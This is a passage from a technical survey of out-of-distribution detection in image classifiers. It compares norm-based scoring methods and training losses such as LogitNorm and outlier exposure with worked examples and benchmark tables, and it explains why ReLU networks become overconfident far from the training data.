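S(x) = Σ_c Σᵢ |p_c − 1/k| · |hᵢ| = ‖h‖₁ · ‖p − u‖₁

Suppose a three-class network gives one input a feature norm of 5 and probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and another a feature norm of 2 and probabilities (0.402, 0.329, 0.269). The probabilities' distances from uniform are 0.66 and 0.14. Multiplying each distance by the feature norm gives GradNorm scores of about 3.3 and 0.27. The first input's score is therefore about 12 times the second's, although its feature norm is only 2.5 times as large.

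GradNorm tends to be larger on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, so Huang and colleagues classify an input as in-distribution (ID) when its score is at or above the threshold. Familiar images score higher because GradNorm's target is the uniform distribution, and the network's confident predictions on them are far from uniform. The ordinary training loss shows the opposite pattern, with small gradients on familiar images, because a trained network fits them well. Huang and colleagues also tested a version with the predicted class as the target. Familiar images had smaller gradients in that version, so they used the negative norm as the score, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar images much less well.

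| Score on the 101-layer network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm alone | 0.747 | 71.0% |
| Distance from uniform alone | 0.817 | 73.2% |
| GradNorm, the product | 0.863 | 54.7% |
| Energy | 0.827 | 71.0% |

The product did better than either factor, so the factors make partly different mistakes. Huang and colleagues present the result as evidence that gradients hold useful information about OOD inputs. The formula suggests a more modest reading, since an ordinary forward pass gives both factors without computing a gradient. Adding gradients from all the other layers, which don't reduce to this product, made the detector worse, raising the FPR95 to 69.4%.

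GradNorm also performed worse as networks grew. Tripling the width of a 101-layer network lowered GradNorm's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789. Its advantage over softmax confidence depends on the scoring rule, as the human-centric comparison showed.

### Counting the inactive features

A feature norm adds up the active features and is blind to the inactive ones. In the hidden-classifier account by Park and colleagues, this loses half of the evidence, because training on a familiar class pushes up the features that belong to the class and pushes the others down to zero. Their negative-aware norm (NAN) brings the zeros back in by dividing by the number of active features, written ‖h‖₀:

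S(x) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

For ReLU features, the negative-aware norm is the average activation of the nonzero features. The feature vectors (3, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 5, but their negative-aware norms are 2.5 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of nonzero features does not fix every failure of the L1 norm. In the earlier four-feature example, the unfamiliar input (3, 0, 3, 0) scores 3, which is still higher than the familiar cat's 2.5.

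The idea that familiar images switch on fewer features can be consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, even though its proponents found that familiar images activate more. Their experiment counted only features above a chosen level, while ‖h‖₀ counts every feature above zero. A familiar image could therefore have more strong activations but fewer activations in total.

Park and colleagues compared the scores on a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average AUROC over the four kinds of OOD data used in the GradNorm experiments, and the AUROC for textures alone.

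| Score | Average AUROC | AUROC on textures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.869 | 0.849 |
| Maximum logit | 0.901 | 0.884 |
| Energy | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| Distance to clusters of training features | 0.910 | 0.970 |
| Negative-aware norm | 0.923 | 0.881 |

The negative-aware norm had the best average without using any training data. It did worse than the distance scores on textures. Park and colleagues attribute this to the norm being, in effect, a classifier's confidence, which tends to be too high far from the training data. Dividing the distance to clusters by the negative-aware norm raised the average to 0.934.

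The L1 norm alone had an AUROC of 0.580 on this same network, as noted earlier, so the division raised it to 0.923. Both norms came from an unusual layer, the hidden layer of a projection head, which is a small extra module used in contrastive training. On the pooled features of an ordinary ResNet-50, the division slightly lowered the AUROC, from 0.871 to 0.863. In the network with the projection head, the count contributed more than the L1 norm. In a wider test on seven OOD datasets, 1/‖h‖₀ alone reached an average AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.604 for the L1 norm alone and 0.874 for their product.

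Average pooling may explain the difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 computes each feature by averaging a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Because ReLU makes these activations nonnegative, their average is zero only if all of them are zero, so inactive features are rare. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that the network can't easily make pooled features inactive.

### Norms from an earlier block

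Feature norms sometimes detect OOD data better when measured before the last hidden layer. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin et al., 2022) found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their norms overlapped with those of in-distribution images. The two groups were easy to separate using norms from the previous block.

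Their score, FeatureNorm, works on the grids of activations that a convolutional block produces, one grid (or "channel") for each feature. It sets negative activations to zero, takes the Euclidean norm of each channel, and averages over the M channels:

S(x) = (1/M) Σₘ √(Σ max(zₘ, 0)²), where the inner sum runs over all positions in channel m

Yu and colleagues choose a block without using any OOD data. As a substitute, they cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the objects but keeps the local detail. For every block, they divide the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of the shuffled image and average the ratio over the training set. They then use the FeatureNorm of the block with the largest average ratio as the detection score.

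| Network and training data | Chosen block | FPR95, FeatureNorm | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.7% | 29.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Last | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 35.6% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Second to last | 35.5% | 58.4% |

The procedure chose the last block for VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so their large gains must come from how FeatureNorm measures activity rather than from moving to an earlier block. On ResNet-50, FeatureNorm did worse than ReAct, which clips unusually large activations and had an FPR95 of 31.4%.

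With ResNet-18, FeatureNorm's results varied widely between datasets. It accepted 7% of house-number images as familiar, compared with 30% for energy, but it accepted 63% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 44% for energy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. Early blocks respond to edges and other local detail, so a plain picture of a digit activates them weakly, while a detailed scene activates them strongly even if it contains nothing from the training classes. A deeper network has more blocks in which that activation can weaken.

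They blame some of the remaining detection errors on batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages from the training data and can make unfamiliar activations large. A ResNet block normalises after its convolution and then adds the result to its input, so inflated activations carry through to the output. When they moved normalisation to the start of each block and retrained the ResNet-18, its FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%, and its FPR95 on Places365 fell from 63% to 49%.

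The chosen block's norm can also improve other scores. Yu and colleagues replaced the norm of the last block with that of the chosen block when computing the ResNet-18's output. This reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 29.7% to 17.6%, a better result than FeatureNorm achieved alone. The improvement suggests that the direction of the final features was still informative and that their norm had made the energy score less accurate.

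### Reshaping the activations

Some detectors keep the energy score but alter the features used to compute it. For each input, ASH and SCALE compute a ratio r, the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones (the top 15%, say). SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(r). ASH, in its most common version, multiplies only the largest activations by exp(r) and sets the rest to zero. The last layer then computes logits from the altered features, and the detector computes the energy score from those logits. The label can still come from the original features.

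The feature vectors (4, 3, 2, 1) and (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L1 norm of 10. If the top two activations count as the largest, the first vector has r = 10/7 and a scaling factor of 4.2, while the second has r = 10/9 and a factor of 3.0. SCALE turns the first into (16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2), and ASH turns it into (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0). Both methods therefore use a larger factor when activation is spread over many features than when it is concentrated in a few. They improve on energy only if familiar inputs tend to have more spread-out activation.

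*DAVIS* reports that ASH and SCALE detect far-OOD images better than the energy score on ResNet-50 but fail on Swin-B. On ResNet-50, the average AUROC on five far-OOD datasets rose from 0.870 for energy to 0.943 for ASH and 0.947 for SCALE, and FPR95 fell from 59% to about 25%. On Swin-B, the AUROC was 0.165 for ASH and 0.285 for SCALE, far below the chance level of 0.5, so both methods ranked most OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet images. *DAVIS* attributes such failures to the way newer networks normalise and activate their features. The ratio r also assumes that activations are never negative, which ReLU guarantees but Swin-B's activation function and normalisation do not.

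### The residual outside the main subspace

All the scores so far miss inputs whose feature vectors differ from the training data only in directions that barely affect the logits, because scores based on the logits barely change for such inputs. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures this difference directly. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and splits each new feature vector into a part inside the subspace they span and a residual R(x) outside it. Familiar inputs should have a small residual, so in this case a *large* norm is the warning sign.

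Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the next step as adding the residual's norm to the logits as one more "virtual" logit. The virtual logit is α‖R(x)‖, where the constant α brings it to the scale of the real logits on training data. The softmax then gives the virtual class a probability, and a high probability marks the input as OOD. That probability falls as the real logits grow and rises with the residual, so it gives the same ranking as

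S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − α‖R(x)‖

which is the energy score with a penalty. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the training features vary almost entirely along the first axis and the last layer uses only the first coordinate. The vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, 2) then have identical logits and identical energy scores, but the second has a residual twenty times as large.

In the ResNet-50 comparison by Park and colleagues, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.919, close to that of the negative-aware norm. It did particularly well on textures, with 0.952 against 0.889 for energy, but was slightly worse than energy on Places (0.871 against 0.877). A scene may consist of features that the network uses often, which would leave little outside the main subspace. Mahalanobis distance also uses the geometry of the training features. It measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, relative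 to the usual spread.

### What pooling discards

In most convolutional image networks, the feature vector h is already a summary. The last block of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 activations, about 100,000 numbers, and global average pooling replaces each channel by its mean. The averages suit classification, where the position of an object rarely matters. They also hide the difference between a channel that responds weakly everywhere and one that responds strongly in one place:

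| Activations in a 2 × 2 channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 4 |

Average pooling can give two channels the same value even when their norms before pooling are 2 and 4. FeatureNorm uses the norms before pooling. For a channel with N non-negative activations, the norm is √(N(mean² + standard deviation²)), so it includes the spread that pooling removes. This may be why FeatureNorm did so well on VGG16 even when computed from the last block.

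DAVIS changes the feature vector to recover information lost by averaging each channel. One version replaces each channel's mean μ with the channel's maximum. The other replaces it with μ + γσ, where σ is the channel's standard deviation and γ is a constant. The new vector goes through the original last layer, and any existing score can then be applied. DAVIS sets γ without OOD data by adding noise to held-out ID images and treating the noisy copies as OOD. The best value ranged from 0.5 for older ImageNet networks to 3 for CIFAR networks.

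The benefit varied greatly between networks. *DAVIS* reports that adding the standard deviation to SCALE on ResNet-50 lowered the average FPR95 only from 24.8% to 22.8%. On Swin-B, adding it to a nearest-neighbour distance lowered the figure from 69.1% to 37.2%. Adding the maximum was less reliable, and on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, it raised the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour distance from 67.2% to 80.7%.

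Catalyst, from the same research group, leaves the features alone and multiplies the final score. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, take one statistic vᵢ from each channel (its mean, standard deviation or maximum), cap it at a constant c so that a few extreme channels cannot dominate, and add up the results:

S(x) = [Σᵢ min(vᵢ, c)] × energy score

If the statistic is the mean and there is no cap, the bracketed term is the L1 feature norm of a ReLU network. Catalyst then has the same form as GradNorm, a feature norm multiplied by a score from the output. This makes it possible to check how much of Catalyst's gain comes from the information that pooling discards and how much from reintroducing the norm.

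| FPR95 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.5% | 57.5% |
| Catalyst with channel means | 24.9% | 28.4% |
| Catalyst with standard deviations | 17.7% | 29.8% |
| Catalyst with maxima | 16.6% | 29.9% |
| SCALE | 21.1% | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation and the maximum clearly beat the mean, so the information that pooling discards was useful. On ImageNet, the mean, the only one of the three that pooling keeps, did slightly better than the other two, and nearly all of the improvement over energy came from the capped feature norm. Catalyst overtook SCALE on ImageNet only when combined with ReAct's clipping, reaching 17.0%.

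Multiplying the two terms works as intended only while the energy score is positive, because a larger factor makes a negative score more negative. Hassan and colleagues preferred it to adding them because addition was more sensitive to its settings. They report only marginal gains over SCALE in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD task, and suggest this is because the features of such similar images are too much alike.

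### The scores compared

Every detector needs some held-out ID inputs to set its threshold. The third column lists what else it needs.

| Score | Inputs | Further data or tuning | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Gaps between logits | None | Often near 1 on OOD inputs; similar classes split the probability |
| Maximum logit | Winning logit | None | Ignores close runners-up |
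| Energy | All logits | None | Depends on a common level that the training loss leaves free |
| Feature norm | Features | None | Ignores which features are active |
| GradNorm | Features and class probabilities | None | Weaker on larger networks |
| Negative-aware norm | Features | None | Large gains only with a projection head; weak on textures |
| FeatureNorm | Channels of one block | Training images, to choose the block | Weak on detailed scenes |
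| ASH and SCALE | Features, then logits | A cut-off for the largest activations | Below chance on Swin-B |
| ViM | Features and logits | Training features | Less useful on scenes than on textures |
| DAVIS | Channels before pooling, then another score | Held-out ID images, to set γ | The maximum version can make a detector worse |
| Catalyst | Channels before pooling and another score | A cap on the channel statistics | Little gain on near-OOD images |

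## Training methods that control the norm

Post-hoc detectors depend on the norms that ordinary training produces, but retraining the network can change those norms. Some methods train the network to give small or uniform outputs on sample outliers. Others use only ID data and change the loss so that increasing a vector's length no longer reduces it. A large norm may then better indicate whether an input is familiar.

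### Small norms for sample outliers

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, observed that a digit classifier often produced shorter feature vectors for characters from an unfamiliar script than for digits. They designed a loss that uses outliers from none of the classes to widen this gap.

They started with what they call the Entropic Open-Set loss. It is the usual cross-entropy for an ID image, and for an outlier it is

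J_E = −(1/k) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where k is the number of classes. This is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/k. If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero achieves that, but so does a long vector that happens to give every class the same logit. The Objectosphere loss rules out the long vector by adding a term for the feature norm:

- J_E + λ · max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)² for an ID image
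- J_E + λ · ‖h‖² for an outlier

The constant ξ is the smallest norm that an ID image can have without a penalty, and λ is the weight of the new term. With ξ = 50, an ID image with a norm of 30 adds 400λ to the loss, and one with a norm of 60 adds nothing.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers. They also tested it on characters from Devanagari, an Indian script absent from training. The last column of the table gives the share of digits that the network both accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the Devanagari characters.

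| Training loss | Mean feature norm, digits | Mean feature norm, unknown inputs | Digits accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no outliers | 94.9 | 32.3 | 8% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 97% |

Training the network to output uniform probabilities produced most of the improvement, and it shrank the norms without an explicit penalty. A common alternative, adding a "none of these" class for the letters, reached 75%.

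The gains were smaller on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses as outliers, the networks were compared at the threshold where each accepted 1% of house-number images. The share of CIFAR-10 images accepted and correctly classified was 46% for cross-entropy, 43% for Entropic Open-Set and 51% for Objectosphere. Multiplying the softmax confidence by the feature norm at test time raised the Objectosphere figure to 55%, so the norm contained information that the confidence did not.

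The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. Training the digit network on letters also protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it on photographs did not protect it against letters. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to letters resembling digits much more than photographs do. A user must also choose λ and ξ, for example by holding back some outlier classes for testing.

### Outlier exposure

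Outlier exposure applies the same idea to the probabilities alone. For ID images x with labels y, outliers x′ and the uniform distribution u, its loss is

L = E[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E[CE(f(x′), u)]

where CE is the cross-entropy and E an average. The second term is the outlier part of the Entropic Open-Set loss with a weight α, so outlier exposure sets no explicit target for the norm.

It is among the strongest methods on standard benchmarks. In *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026), it raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 0.880 to 0.949, using about 30,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers. The pictures most similar to the training classes produced nearly all of the gain. Using only the 13,035 pictures whose features pointed almost the same way as a class average gave an AUROC of 0.945. A group of 1,289 less similar pictures gave only 0.888, although the group's size may explain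 part of the difference.

A method can also score well because its training outliers resemble the test data. The near-OOD test for CIFAR-100 combines CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.809 | 0.776 |
| Outliers from other ImageNet classes | 0.999 | 0.774 |
| Outliers from Places365 (scenes) | 0.952 | 0.751 |

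In the second row, the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet shared no classes, but both came from ImageNet. Detection of Tiny ImageNet became almost perfect, while detection of CIFAR-10 did not improve, a difference that an average over the two would not show.

Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at handling covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without ImageNet outliers. They tested both networks on images of the same classes from two other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images altered by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these covariate-shifted images by "over 10%", although it improved detection on most of the semantic-shift tests, MNIST being an exception.

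That wording could mean percentage points or a relative loss. For a network that was 80% accurate, accuracy would fall below 70% in the first case and below 72% in the second, a large drop either way. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training, which makes the network uncertain about a wide range of images. A blurred photograph of a dog may resemble the outliers enough to shrink the gaps between its logits, making it easier for the wrong class to have the largest logit.

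### LogitNorm: no reward for longer logits

LogitNorm, the method that Wei and colleagues proposed, needs no outliers. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding longer logit vectors for correctly classified images, as explained earlier. LogitNorm removes that reward by dividing the logits by their own norm and by a constant τ, called the temperature, before computing the loss:

L = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / (τ‖f‖))]

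The divided vector always has length 1/τ. The logit vectors (0.4, 0.2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) point in the same direction, so with τ = 1 they all have a loss of 0.72 if the first class is correct. With cross-entropy on the undivided logits, the longest vector has by far the smallest loss.

The gradient shows the same thing. Let p be the probabilities computed from the divided logits, let e_y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and write g = p − e_y. By the chain rule,

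∂L/∂f = [g − (g · f̂) f̂] / (τ‖f‖)

The subtraction removes the component of g along f̂, the direction of the logits. A small gradient step on the logits can therefore change their direction but, to first order, not their norm.

A fixed length also limits how small the loss can get. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is at least log(1 + (k − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is about 0.80 for ten classes and a temperature τ of 1. They therefore use a much smaller temperature, 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes this lower bound negligible.

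At test time the detector uses the undivided logits, so it can still use their norm. Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with ordinary training and with a loss that penalises large logit norms. The norms for OOD data come from images of house numbers, and the AUROC of softmax confidence is averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training loss on CIFAR-10 | Mean logit norm, ID | Mean logit norm, OOD | Ratio | AUROC |
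|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 0.916 |
| Cross-entropy plus a norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 0.969 |

The penalty made all the norms small, which did not help. LogitNorm made the OOD norms small relative to the ID norms. Its loss does not require this gap, which was found in experiments and is not guaranteed.

LogitNorm cut the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, however, it barely improved detection of scenes from Places365, where FPR95 fell from 81.1% to 80.2%.

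LogitNorm's effect on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, depends on whether the logits are rescaled after training. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised this error from 3.2% to 67.0% because it made the network far too unconfident. The network was right about 95% of the time, but ten logits with a norm of 1.48 cannot give any class a probability above 0.35. Dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out ID data, reduced the error to 0.4%, compared with 0.7% for cross-entropy after the same adjustment. A system that uses the probabilities directly needs this rescaling.

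### Later tests and an extension

The original LogitNorm experiments used six OOD datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes, none of which closely resemble the CIFAR classes. LogitNorm performed less well in later tests on near-OOD data. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and scored images by softmax confidence. LogitNorm raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.852 to 0.915 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.746. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.785.

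On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues and Abrahao both found that LogitNorm improved the near-OOD score over a baseline of 0.880, but the score reached 0.923 in one set of experiments and 0.897 in the other.

LogitNorm can also fail badly with scores other than softmax confidence. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, Abrahao measured an AUROC of 0.297 for the energy score after LogitNorm training, compared with 0.825 after ordinary training. The small size of the logits may be the cause. If one of 200 logits is 1.5 and the rest are 0, the energy score is only 0.017 higher than if all of them are 0, so a tiny shift in all the logits can change the score more than the one large logit does. Wei and colleagues avoided this by dividing the logits by 0.1 or 0.01 before computing the energy, but Abrahao's formula omits this step.

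Ding and colleagues point to another weakness. After LogitNorm training, the features of CIFAR-10 images varied along only a few directions, which leaves less information for scores that use the features. Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries instead of by the logit norm. If c is the predicted class and w_i is the row of W for class i, that distance is

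D(h) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (f_c − fᵢ) / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖, summing over the other classes i

Each term is the distance from h to the surface where classes c and i have equal logits. If the last layer has no biases, doubling h doubles both the logits and D(h), so lengthening the features still doesn't lower the loss. Doubling W doubles the logits but leaves D(h) unchanged. The weights can therefore replace the temperature, and ELogitNorm has no τ to tune.

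On ImageNet, ELogitNorm reached an AUROC of 0.932 on far-OOD data and 0.769 on near-OOD data, better than both cross-entropy and LogitNorm. It also worked with more detection scores. For example, it raised SCALE's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.865 to 0.969. But on CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC with softmax confidence was 0.797, still slightly below cross-entropy's.

### Normalising features in training only

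*T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) normalises the features instead of the logits. The network replaces the feature vector h with h/(τ‖h‖) during training and when predicting a class. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, every feature vector has length 10 when it enters the last layer. The detector skips the normalisation and computes its score from h/τ.

Suppose a familiar image has features (0.9, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (0.2, 0). Normalising them and scaling by 10 turns both into (10, 0), so their logits and every score based on them are identical. With the scaling alone, the last layer receives (9, 0) and (2, 0), which still differ in norm. Regmi and colleagues suggest that training places familiar images near the surface of a sphere, while unfamiliar images lack the features needed to reach it.

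The comparison of the methods used three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. DICE, one of the scores, uses only the most important weights of the last layer.

| Average FPR95 | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.9% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Energy | 40.6% | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| DICE | 34.5% | 55.3% | 20.1% |

T2FNorm was only slightly better than LogitNorm with softmax confidence. Its main advantage was that it also worked with the other scores. Regmi and colleagues found that LogitNorm leaves the last layer with many similar weights close to zero. This may explain why LogitNorm does so badly with DICE, because no small set of weights stands out as important.

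### When zero is too small

Abrahao's own method, GEODE, trains on artificial outliers. It shuffles each feature separately across a batch of ID images, so a new vector might take its first feature from a cat, its second from a truck and its third from a frog. The simplest way to use these vectors is to push all their norms to zero. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, this improved the AUROC of both softmax confidence and energy by 3.8 percentage points.

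Other scores got worse. The AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell by only 0.3 points, but Abrahao describes scores based on the norm or on Euclidean distance as "broken". Abrahao's explanation is that some shuffled vectors land close to a real class, and pulling them to zero distorts the feature space around that class. However, Abrahao gives no AUROC to support the word "broken", and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the difference between the average ID and near-OOD norms grew from 0.32 to 0.81. The damage to norm-based scores therefore needs a clearer test.

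GEODE replaces zero with a target that depends on direction:

t = s² · α · r

Here r is the average ID feature norm, s is the cosine similarity between the outlier and the nearest class average, and α is a constant, usually 0.2. If r is 6, an outlier with s = 0.9 has a target norm t of about 1, and one with s = 0.1 has a target of about 0.01. The loss adds (‖h‖ − t)² for each outlier. An optional term penalises ID images with norms below r, much as Objectosphere does with ξ.

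| Change in near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, in points | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outliers pushed to zero | +3.8 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| GEODE without the ID term | +1.4 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| GEODE with the ID term | +2.3 | +4.7 | −1.6 |

The version without the ID term improved all three scores, but its gain in softmax confidence was less than half that of the version with the term. The benefits did not carry over well to larger label sets. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, GEODE's softmax AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.833 for ordinary training.

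### Accuracy and retraining

Most of these methods cost little accuracy on ordinary ID images, at least in the experiments that measured it:

| Method and experiment | ID data | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, Abrahao | CIFAR-10 | 95.22% | 94.24% |
| LogitNorm, Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.75% | 94.69% |
| LogitNorm, Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.47% | 76.06% |
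| ELogitNorm, Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.47% | 77.37% |
| GEODE without the ID term, Abrahao | CIFAR-10 | 95.22% | 95.05% |

Regmi and colleagues also report no loss of accuracy for T2FNorm. But the large drop that Li and colleagues found for outlier exposure was on shifted images, so a method that loses little accuracy on ID images could still lose much more on shifted ones.

All of these methods require training a new network or fine-tuning an existing one, and longer training can improve detection on its own. On CIFAR-100, Abrahao trained GEODE for 400 passes through the data and reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.819. Training with ordinary cross-entropy gave 0.803 after 100 passes and 0.817 after 400, so longer training accounts for most of GEODE's gain over the 100-pass baseline.

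Retraining may also make the features less useful for other tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of an image network. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at detecting OOD images, but their features were worse for learning to classify new datasets. Earlier work cited there found that normalising the features encourages neural collapse.

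## Why unfamiliar inputs can produce large norms

None of these training methods guarantees a small output for every unfamiliar input. For one common kind of network, such a guarantee is provably impossible, because the logits grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. Photographs cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, since pixel values have a maximum. But they can still produce large outputs if they activate a few features abnormally strongly or contain features that the network associates with a known class.

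### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem applies to classifiers built from linear layers and ReLU activations, including convolutional networks with ordinary pooling.

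In the simplest case, the input is a single number x and the logits for two classes are x and 0. The confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.73 at x = 1 and above 0.9999 at x = 10. The confidence at x = 10 is this high even if every training example lies between −2 and 2.

The proof shows that every such network behaves like this one far enough out. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a chain of linear steps, so its logits have the form Vx + a. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.

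The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back. As there are only finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes i and j at the point αx is

α(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x + (aᵢ − aⱼ)

where vᵢ is the row of V for class i. The gap changes at a constant rate as α grows. If one class has the largest value of v·x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1. A large gap requires at least one large logit, so the logit norm grows too. So does the feature norm, because the last layer's weights are fixed.

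The theorem says "almost any" input because two classes can tie for the largest v·x. It also requires that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. A small network with logits 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 2) and 0 illustrates both the rule and an exception:

| x | First logit | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
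| −10 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | First | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | First | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 16 | −10 | Second | 0.99995 |

Below zero, both units are off and both rows of V are zero, so the confidence stays at 0.50. Above zero the theorem applies, but its effect appears only when x is large enough. If the training data lie around x = 2, confidence first falls as x increases, then rises again in the other class. A test at x = 5 would therefore suggest that unfamiliar inputs have small norms, while a test at x = 16 would suggest that they have large ones.

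Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't help. In the two-logit example, if we divide by 100, the network still reaches the same confidence, but at an input 100 times further out.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points xₗ:

f_k(x) = Σₗ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Suppose there are two classes with one training point each, at 1 and −1, with γ = 1 and a bump of height 5 at each point. The confidence is 0.99 at x = 1 but only about 0.5002 at x = 4. Hein and colleagues also derived a formula for how far an input must be from the training points to guarantee confidence near 1/K. In this example, the formula guarantees a confidence within 0.01 of one half at any distance above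 about 2.5 from the nearest training point.

### When outputs grow and when they settle

The theorem by Hein and colleagues and the reversion to a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues observed can both hold for the same network, although they seem to contradict each other. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies the output by 1,000. Suppose such a network has two classes and a single output, the gap between the logits. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 produces an output of 0.01, the confidence is 0.5025. The same input at 1,000 times the length produces an output of 10 and a confidence above 0.9999. The theorem by Kang and colleagues covers inputs of length 1 in directions to which the weights barely respond, while Hein and colleagues fix the direction and let the length grow.

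Photographs can't be scaled up much, because an image with even one fully white pixel would leave the valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until their networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor required was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

They then clipped the scaled pixel values to the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Scaling by 8.1 and then clipping sets every value above about 0.12 to the maximum, which makes nearly nine in ten values identical. Few photographs look like that, but keeping pixel values in the valid range clearly does not guarantee low confidence.

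Some normalisation layers limit how large the output norm can get. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations using their own mean and standard deviation, so multiplying them all by 10 barely changes the layer's output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so it does not impose this limit.

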